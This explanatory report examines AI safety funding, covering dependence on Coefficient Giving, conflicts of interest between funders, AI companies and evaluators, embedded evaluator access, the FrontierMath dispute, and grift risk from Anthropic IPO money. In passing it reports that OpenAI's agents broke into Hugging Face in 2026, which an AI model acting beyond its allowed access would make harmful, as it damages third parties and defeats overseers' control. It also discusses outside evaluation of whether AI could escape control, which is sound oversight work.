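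People who rely on grants also have evidence that they can lose funding over their public statements. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation to a researcher because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Manifund's report of the withdrawal does not describe the statements, which may have had nothing to do with funders. A donor can reasonably refuse to support someone whose views it finds disturbing, but other applicants do not know exactly which statements would lose them a grant, so a cautious one will also avoid saying things the donor would have accepted.

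Dependence on Coefficient has not silenced all of its critics. It probably makes junior people more careful about criticizing it, because they have the most to lose. 80,000 Hours has found applicants anxious to follow even a grantmaker's passing suggestions. No one knows how many people have held back a serious criticism.

### Lewars's case for a second Coefficient

In a 2026 essay, Lewars would rather have two funders of Coefficient Giving's present size than one twice as big. The choice matters because staff at AI companies may soon give away tens of billions of dollars, and they could give much of it to existing funders or build new ones.

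Lewars thinks concentration should be judged by what would happen if the main funder withdrew. Many of Coefficient's grantees could find no other funder able to supply most of their budget, so their survival may depend on one grantmaker's judgement where experts could easily disagree. Colleagues can challenge that grantmaker, but Lewars expects better checks from people at a separate organisation, with a different office and leadership.

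A large funder also faces a practical problem, because a $100,000 grant to a new project and a $100 million grant to an established one call for different speeds, background checks and attitudes to failure. *We're building grantmaking.ai* similarly says that many small AI safety projects fall below the big funders' threshold or outside their networks. Coefficient seems to have accepted some of this, since in September 2026 it handed its career grants to BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants quickly. BlueDot can make its own decisions but still relies partly on Coefficient's money.

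Lewars also doubts that any large funder can more than double its giving each year. Coefficient's recent growth is partial evidence against this. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about twice as much as the year before, and its commitments to AI safety have nearly tripled. But faster growth does not reduce a grantee's dependence on Coefficient.

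Lewars has a financial interest in this argument as the founder of Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and the manager of a global health fund that might attract some of the new money. Lewars discloses these conflicts and tells readers to discount the advice. But the argument does not depend on Lewars's neutrality, because Berger and Moskovitz have said much the same about the danger of relying on one funder.

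### The case for one expert funder

Good grantmakers are scarce. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new recruit to Coefficient's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That estimate comes from a job advertisement, but Manifund's staffing figures also suggest a shortage of experienced people. About 75 of the roughly 140 people it counts working on AI safety at these funders are at Coefficient. A new foundation might have to hire from that same small group, which would leave the field with two weaker teams instead of a single strong one. Lewars admits that new funders would probably make worse grants at first, but thinks they could recruit from outside the usual circles, for example from the many aid workers who recently lost their jobs.

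Having one funder also reduces duplicated effort. With five, an applicant may have to fill in five forms with nearly the same questions, and five grantmakers may investigate the same project. Two of them may unknowingly fund the same work while another project runs out of money.

The most serious objection to having many funders is the unilateralist's curse. If each funder can act alone, a harmful project gets money as long as the most optimistic funder approves it. Suppose each funder judges independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular harmful project. With five funders, the chance that the project gets money is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Lewars thinks the new money could support at most about fifteen large funders, which would raise the chance to 54%.

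The same arithmetic applies to good projects. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, five independent funders will all reject it only 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Adding funders therefore makes both good and bad projects more likely to go ahead, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad one can do. A useless research paper wastes a salary, but a political campaign that turns lawmakers against AI safety, or a discovery that makes dangerous AI easier to build, may be impossible to undo.

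Funders can reduce the curse by talking to each other. The philosophers who described it suggested that people who can act alone should share what they know and give weight to the group's judgement, rather than that one person should have all the power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did something like this in 2026, when it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel could not veto any grants. Four of its members are publicly known, and at least one of them, FAR.AI, relies on grants, so panels of this kind have their own conflicts of interest.

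Several large funders that consult each other on risky grants seem better than either a single funder or dozens that never talk to each other. But if the others all end up deferring to Coefficient because it has the most staff and experience, the field will still depend on one funder's judgment, even though its money comes from several.

### Coefficient's own call for more funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, agrees that the field needs other funders. It had planned for years to advise other donors, and its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes 2024 as the year it began to do so on a large scale. In an October 2025 appeal for new donors, Coefficient said it could usually recommend grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures did not want to fund some excellent work.

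Policy groups gain the most from having donors besides Coefficient, because lawmakers care who pays for the advice they get. A conservative think tank is more persuasive with identifiably conservative backers, and a European one with European backers. Many of Coefficient's strongest grantees also want most of their money to come from other sources. If a group accepts at most one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere, a $1 million gift from a new donor can allow it to take another $1 million from Good Ventures.

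By then Coefficient was advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety. Having many donors reduces the financial risk, since they are unlikely to all withdraw at once, but it protects much less against bad judgement if they all take the same advice. Coefficient says that it helps donors with their own independent giving and does not generally pool their money. It also directs them to two rivals, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

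Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed in 2024 about whether a new donor who worked through Open Philanthropy could be truly independent. Habryka thought its staff would still worry about Moskovitz's reputation, and that a very large donor should set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz said his influence came only from the lack of other donors, and offered to leave the board if that would help. The field has had little chance to find out who was right because, as Manifund noted in the summer of 2026, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been in AI safety for a long time.

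## Conflicts of interest between funders, AI companies and evaluators

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or family tie that could sway a decision, whether or not it does. AI safety has many such conflicts because some of the people who fund the work, build AI systems or evaluate them are married to each other, used to be colleagues or have shared a house.

### Kinds of conflict and the usual remedies

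Suppose a grantmaker's brother runs a research nonprofit. If the nonprofit applies for money and the grantmaker has to decide, the conflict is actual. Before it applies, the conflict is potential. If the brother left the nonprofit last year but other applicants still think he runs it, the conflict is perceived. The family tie then doesn't affect the decision, but people have some reason to distrust it.

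Organisations have four common remedies for conflicts of interest. Disclosure means telling others about the tie. Recusal removes the conflicted person from the decision. Divestment means giving up the interest, for instance by selling shares. In an outside review, someone with no tie checks the judgement or makes a new one.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy but the weakest, because the conflicted person may still make the decision. Recusal does little if the decision passes to a subordinate or to a colleague with the same friends. Divestment can remove a conflict that comes from owning shares, but not one that comes from a marriage. Outside review may be the best remedy, but it needs an expert with no ties, who is hard to find in a field this small.

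### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

Near the end of its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

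Open Philanthropy justified the grant more by the influence it would bring than by what the money would buy. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the only organizations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were at the front of the field and employed top researchers. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. A board seat would let Karnofsky argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems, and he planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy also hoped working with OpenAI would make safety research more respectable and improve safety researchers' career prospects.

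One objection is that the grant gave money and credibility to a company that was speeding up the technology Open Philanthropy feared. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and became a leader in the commercial race. Open Philanthropy had foreseen part of this objection. It wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and it planned to review each year whether the partnership was changing anything. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and it is hard to tell whether his seat made OpenAI safer, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it.

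The other objection concerns personal ties. Open Philanthropy said it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether those two gave an opinion on this grant. It consulted several other organisations, including AI companies and safety groups, but described no recusal or independent review. It listed the existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would help communication. They probably did, but they also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially or to withdraw later.

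An executive director was overseeing a very large grant to his housemates' employer, which is an actual conflict of interest by any ordinary definition. This doesn't prove that the ties produced the grant. A funder who shared his beliefs but had never met the Amodeis could have given the same published reasons and might have made the same grant.

### Why the funder stopped publishing its ties

Five months later Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organisation had changed its mind about what was important to share publicly, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. The organisation left a few in place where people had already discussed them in public or where readers needed them to understand a grant. It also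 said that ruling out every grant involving a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

The privacy argument has some merit, because a junior grantmaker may not want a permanent web page recording whom they once dated, and the partner never agreed to it. However, a funder could disclose the tie without names, for example by writing that one of the people who approved a grant had a close relative on the grantee's staff. Without at least that much disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether the people who approved a grant had personal ties to the grantee.

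Staff still have to disclose their ties internally. Under the conflict policy that Open Philanthropy summarised in 2025, shortly before it changed its name, each grant investigator keeps a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and mentees. The legal team marks the serious conflicts and, for each one, may tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Staff also may not trade shares on a restricted list, and must report any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse.

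These rules are stricter than what Open Philanthropy described for the OpenAI grant. They would probably work well for lower-ranking grantmakers, but they would work less well for the chief executive, because the legal team consults the organisation's leaders about how to handle conflicts and would probably be reluctant to tell the chief executive to step aside. Outsiders also cannot check how often anyone does so.

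### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The Amodeis left OpenAI and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and Daniela Amodei its president. Karnofsky, who is now married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. A co-founder of the field's largest funder therefore works for a company that many of the funder's grantees study or assess.

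*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter that is very critical of these arrangements, looked for signs that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants and found none. Its claim that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence goes too far, because Coefficient's staff have to list close friends and mentors, who for some presumably include Karnofsky. The newsletter also puts Coefficient's total giving since 2011 at about $336 million, around a twentieth of the true figure, so its other numbers need checking.

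Philanthropic money tied to AI companies may soon create a bigger conflict of interest than marriage. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees plan to donate too. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Donating 10% of that a year would mean $37 billion annually. Most of this money depends on the two companies listing on the stock market, and only a small part would go to AI safety.

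Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in Anthropic shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. If a damning report took 10% off the share price, the foundation would lose $100 million, twenty times the evaluator's annual grant. Even if the foundation never mentions this and sincerely wants the truth, the evaluator's director can calculate the same loss. The problem largely disappears if the foundation sells the shares and buys something unrelated to AI before making grants.

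TNW also points out that if AI shares crash, the money for checking AI systems will shrink just as companies come under pressure to cut corners. Berger, Coefficient's head, defends philanthropic funding by arguing that governments move slowly and AI companies should not regulate themselves. He said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That is true of its money so far, which comes mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, but Moskovitz was among the investors Anthropic named when it announced its first large funding round in 2021.

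### Who pays the evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could escape their developers' control, has the strictest published rules on funding. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. However, it uses a large amount of free computing credit from the companies it assesses.

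Coefficient is not among the supporters METR names, which fits the newsletter's claim that METR set out to avoid relying on the dominant funder. METR still has some indirect links, because it benefits from recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, that fund's main backer, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Moskovitz is paying for part of the fund's 2026 grants. METR's rule against money from AI company employees, as worded, does not bar donations from an early investor.

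Other groups have made different choices.

| Group | Main source of money | Link to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations, individual donors and some government money | Refuses cash from the companies and their employees; accepts free computing credit |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving, including one grant of $36.6 million | Helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents |
| Epoch AI | Mostly grants and donations | Accepts money from AI companies, including Google |
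| SaferAI | Jaan Tallinn | An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board |
| Goodfire | Investors | Anthropic bought shares in 2025; Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI |

Redwood is an example of how philanthropic money can end up paying for an investigation that a company needs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. TNW calls this the nearest thing to an independent audit of a frontier company's worst incident. Redwood's link to Coefficient gave it no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, so the funding looks more like a problem of dependence than a conflict of interest. METR's website now lists Greenblatt among its staff, a sign of how few people do this work.

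Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has the most complicated conflicts of interest. One of its shareholders competes with OpenAI, the company it is assessing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The shareholder's interest might lead Goodfire to be hard on OpenAI, while the possibility of a sale might lead it to be lenient, and these biases are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

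### Friends, former employers and job offers

An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still have personal ties to their staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and that METR could not meet that standard. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had also attacked several evaluators for being close to effective altruism.

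Pay is another source of pressure on evaluators. METR's founder wrote on the EA Forum, as elizabethbarnes, that judging a company's increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for that company. METR therefore competes with AI companies for staff. An evaluator who might later want a much better-paid job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy the company.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has tried to set common rules. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, the forum said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings. Its longer standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

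In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found large gaps in that checklist. The checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company during the evaluation, but not whether they left the month before, consulted for it or have a job offer from it. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may not vote on a recommendation if they have a relevant tie to a company, including one that sells a rival product.

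Bak-Coleman found real cases that the checklist missed. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was talking to Anthropic about a job, and the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote another group's evaluation of an OpenAI model. AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which should cover such cases, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. The gap is therefore easy to fix by adding a few questions. Disclosing job talks is still a weaker remedy than taking the person off the team until the talks end.

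Bak-Coleman's first essay on the subject, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds that the same names recur on the boards and staff lists of the forum's members. The people who wrote the standard are largely the people it covers.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In one well-known case, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, did not initially disclose OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch updated the FrontierMath paper at the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

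Readers on LessWrong took this up in January 2025, when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known this. They might reasonably have wanted to decide whether to help an AI company test its products, and readers of the December announcement might have wanted to know about the company's access.

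Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch would keep a separate set hidden from OpenAI to check the company's results. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

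The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, much lower than the 25% from OpenAI's own test in December 2024. The gap does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

Epoch AI has admitted the secrecy. No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch altered anything in OpenAI's favour. But a verbal promise was weak protection for a benchmark that people used to judge how fast AI was advancing. Epoch now says on its website that it built the benchmark with OpenAI and that some of its funding comes from AI companies.

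### How Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors in

Outside assessors used to have little freedom to publish. When METR's team first worked with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it signed confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* advises against regarding either model as "audited".

The terms of outside evaluation changed quickly in the second half of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI followed in November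 with four assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The agreements differ from one another.

| Company and assessor | Access | Limits on what the assessor publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
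| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI and METR | Records and models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with selected models, internal tests and records | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
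| OpenAI and Goodfire | Tools for examining models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some lessons |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out the terms of its assessment of OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says it takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may come and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will send its full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sending the full findings there is a useful safeguard, although the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

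Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and other researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx said employees matter because they tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

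Apollo's right to explain publicly how the restrictions affected its work partly addresses the problem of redaction, as does METR's similar right at Anthropic. METR used its right in November, in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

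Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and people worried about an AI race might welcome it. But it is also a commercial reason, and the report is about Anthropic itself. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word.

### Whether the ties have changed any findings

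The ties described so far all exist, but it is much harder to find evidence that any of them changed an evaluator's conclusions, and most critics do not claim to have such evidence.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators will criticise AI companies despite conflicts of interest. In a review published in May 2026, METR found that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. SaferAI, which grades AI companies on safety, has lowered Anthropic's score three times despite getting most of its money from an early Anthropic investor. It still ranks Anthropic first, which could reflect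 bias or could mean that Anthropic is the best of a poor group.

Published criticism shows that an evaluator is willing to disagree with a company, but not that it disagreed as strongly as it would have without its tie to the company. A better test is to compare a report before and after the company sees it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes after feedback and kept all its conclusions. This is METR's own account, and even if it is accurate, the reviewers could have softened their first draft because they knew Anthropic would read it.

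Medical researchers have compared large numbers of drug trials with and without industry funding and found that such funding can bias results. There are not yet enough comparable AI evaluation reports to test for a similar bias. Unequal access also makes the comparison harder, since an evaluator who has never had a company's cooperation will usually have seen less evidence. Companies can also stop inviting an evaluator they dislike, and outsiders might not learn why.

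It can also be unclear which finding a company would prefer. The METR team that had a member in job talks with Anthropic estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This alarmed people who fear that AI will soon build its own successors, but it might have pleased an investor deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares.

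## Grift: how fast-growing funding attracts insincere applicants

Few people bother to fake an interest in a field with little money, but once grants are large and quick to get, some may find it worthwhile, and the staff who choose between applicants have less time to catch them. Effective altruists worried about this in the spring of 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was arriving, and again in 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares.

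### Why AI safety grants are hard to vet

AI safety work is harder to measure than the work of a charity that hands out malaria nets, which can count the nets. It aims to prevent a disaster that may be years away, and if the disaster never comes, nobody will know which grants helped. In the meantime funders have to judge the work itself, and experts disagree about what good work is and even about whether some of it does harm. Some critics of the AI companies argue that technical safety research can make a catastrophe more likely by reassuring lawmakers that the companies have the problem under control.

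The most promising grant applications can also be the easiest to fake. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* explained that much of the potential gain in philanthropy lies in neglected areas, where funders understand the subject less well and applicants have shorter track records. Someone with a new idea about how AI systems might deceive people, for example, may have no past work to show, unlike a laboratory applying for its fourth grant.

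A grantmaker who cannot judge the work tends to judge the applicant, who is often a friend or a friend's colleague. This has some value, since it is hard to fake a belief for years in front of people one lives and works with, but it also rewards charm. Someone once joked to an effective altruist that a few weeks of mingling in Oxford would win more support for work on EU policy than the same weeks spent writing. The effective altruist hoped this was untrue and refused to take part in such a system, but admitted that a person more prone to grift would take part and gain more influence.

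Urgency makes this problem worse. Calling former employers, reading an applicant's earlier work and asking a second expert might take a month. To a grantmaker who expects dangerous AI within a few years, that is a serious delay, while the harm from a bad grant is hard to see.

### Fraud, exaggeration, relabelling and honest failure

Suppose a funder pays $200,000 for a test that detects deception by AI systems, and a year later there is no test. The applicant may have committed fraud, never meaning to build one and spending the money on a flat. Or the applicant may have meant to build it but exaggerated by describing a rough sketch as a working prototype, though a serious enough lie about the prototype could also be fraud. The applicant may instead have relabelled existing work, adding the word "safety" to general software tests to get the grant. Or the applicant may have worked hard and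 found that the test could not be built, which is an honest failure and a useful one if published.

Bank records would reveal the flat, but they would not distinguish between the other three cases, because the money in all three went on salaries and computers.

Relabelling is the hardest to judge, because the work may be valuable anyway. Animal charities have presented projects meant to reduce chickens' suffering as climate projects when pitching to climate donors. The projects may have some climate benefit, but the donors would probably have wanted to know the real aim. People who do care about the cause also have mixed motives. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes Ozy Brennan's 2024 complaint that some effective altruists seemed drawn to travel, adventure and famous people, and that saving the world is also high-status.

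### The warnings of 2022

*The vultures are circling* (CitizenTen, 2022) described 16-year-olds receiving more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds receiving six- or seven-figure grants. It said people were boasting online that "all I had to do was pretend to care about x". CitizenTen had heard of chat groups for gaming grant applications, and pointed to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered young people $50,000 without conditions. The post cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, to argue that funders who reward talk of community building will get more of that talk.

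When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen replied that the evidence was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to". CitizenTen had already written in the post that sincere applicants far outnumbered insincere ones. One reader objected that publicising easy money could attract the people CitizenTen was warning about, and CitizenTen agreed.

Kuhn (2022), in *The biggest risk of free spending EA is not optics*, thought the main danger of generous funding was people who did not share the movement's values at all. Other writers that spring had missed this, in Kuhn's view, and worried instead that lavish spending would look bad to outsiders or that generous grants would cloud the judgement of well-meaning people.

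Kuhn argued that, without countermeasures, the movement would end up "closer to 100% grift". Kuhn expected grifters to take more than half of the money, though a half share would be tolerable: the movement would do half as much good, while the best projects are many times better than the average one. Grifters put all their effort into getting money and position, while sincere people spend most of theirs on the work, so grifters rise faster. Once in charge, they prefer colleagues who will not expose them, and they control what their superiors and funders hear. Sincere people find such places unpleasant and leave.

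The model came from large companies, and in particular from *Moral Mazes*, a book about how corporate managers get ahead. Kuhn gave the example of a manager at a well-known firm whose group was so hard to work with that senior people from other groups signed a memo opposing the manager's promotion. The firm refused the promotion but granted it in the next round. Kuhn blamed the eventual promotion on bad information that the manager and the manager's allies had given the decision-maker.

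Kuhn's evidence from EA was much weaker. Several people told Kuhn they had heard others say that the right words would get them free things. One person with substantial funding from large EA donors admitted that the case for their work was tenuous by the donors' values, although Kuhn thought it would do a lot of good if it succeeded. Kuhn could recall the community expelling only one grifter, an organisation called Intentional Insights. "Grifter" was Kuhn's word, not a finding by a court or an outside investigator.

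### Would grifters take over?

The first commenter to object to Kuhn's argument said that applicants might get a first grant by talking well, but would need results to get more. The commenter added that funders were quick but not careless, and had turned down many committed effective altruists. The commenter also argued that anyone who rose to power would either have failed and been found out or have produced good results, in which case it would hardly matter whether they began as a grifter.

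The last point holds only if people can recognise good results, which is difficult in AI safety. When another reader asked which AI safety organisations had lost funding over poor results, commenters named a university research centre and RAISE, a project that had published its own post-mortem. These two examples show that organisations can lose funding for this reason, but not how often they do.

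Kuhn's conclusion also depends on rates that nobody has measured. Suppose 5% of a community are grifters, nobody new joins, and each year 15% of the sincere members leave but only 5% of the grifters do. Grifters would make up half of the community after about 26 years, or in under 10 if 30% of the sincere members left each year. Their share grows in both cases, but 26 years gives a field plenty of time to notice the problem and respond.

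A third reader thought that few people are pure grifters, but that among ten sincere effective altruists, the one most inclined to self-promotion may end up with the most influence. This seems more likely than a takeover by impostors, and it would be harder to stop because no one involved has to lie.

Kuhn still thought more funding was probably good overall, and ran out of time before suggesting any remedies. Six months later FTX collapsed and much of the money disappeared, which ended the debate about having too much of it.

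### The money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. The offering valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Anthropic and many of its founders and staff had already promised to give away part of their shares, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The table gives rough values, with Anthropic figures calculated at $83 a share.

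| Source of money | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company owns the fund and has announced no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic employees | $20 billion | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts of shares | $46 billion | Depends on what employees give |
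| 80% of the Anthropic founders' shares | $112 billion | The founders can withdraw the pledge, and cannot sell some shares for up to a year |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $220 billion, at a valuation from spring 2026 | Depends on OpenAI's value and the foundation's choice of causes |

The first three figures are based on a TechCrunch estimate, which Canelakes (2026) recalculated in *'Voluntary, revocable'* as the share price moved. They totalled $156 billion at about $95 a share, where the stock traded early on its first day, and $144 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. The $12 billion paper loss over four days is more than six times what Manifund expects all the main AI safety funders to give in 2026.

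Estimates of the founders' pledge have risen even more. Transformer put it at $37.8 billion in March, using Anthropic's valuation at the time. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimated $79.4 billion in October from a later private share price. At the offering price, it is worth $112 billion. The pledge itself did not change over this period. Anthropic described it in its filing with the regulator as a voluntary and revocable expression of intent, and the founders have not fixed the timing, amounts or recipients.

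Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, gives some reason for doubt. He told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic employees have a strong incentive to give, because the company matches share donations three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. But they can put the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the tax benefit immediately and has no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

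Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large gifts to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Many Anthropic employees care about global health or animals. But even a small share would greatly increase the field's funding. One per cent of the $248 billion in the four Anthropic rows is about $2.5 billion, more than the main AI safety funders together expect to give in 2026.

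Most of this money has not reached any charity, but potential applicants already know about it. In *Maybe this will sound impolite*, a 2026 EA Forum post, the writer quoted CitizenTen's warning and asked whether the movement was now "in the vulture-feeding business". The writer could accept newcomers who saw AI safety as just another job, but feared scammers drawn by what the post called a "37–100 billion dollar billboard", a reference to a widely shared estimate of the coming money. By then it was hardly possible to keep the money secret, because a company has to publish its plans before selling shares and charities need time to prepare.

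### How hurried vetting multiplies the problem

An invented example shows the combined effect of more insincere applicants and weaker checks. Suppose 100 people apply for grants of equal size and 5 are insincere. Careful vetting lets through 20% of the insincere applicants and 90% of the sincere ones. On average, the funder then makes 1 grant to an insincere applicant and 85.5 to sincere ones, so about 1% of its grants go to insincere applicants.

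Now suppose easy money raises the number of insincere applicants to 25, and hurried staff approve half of them. There are then 12.5 bad grants and 67.5 good ones, so about 16% of grants are bad. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| Share of grants that go to insincere applicants | Careful vetting (20% of them pass) | Hurried vetting (50% pass) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% of applicants are insincere | 1.2% | 2.8% |
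| 25% of applicants are insincere | 6.9% | 15.6% |

In this example, the change in who applies does more damage than rushed vetting, but a funder has more control over the vetting. Even with the worse set of applicants, careful vetting leads to fewer than half as many bad grants per hundred as rushed vetting.

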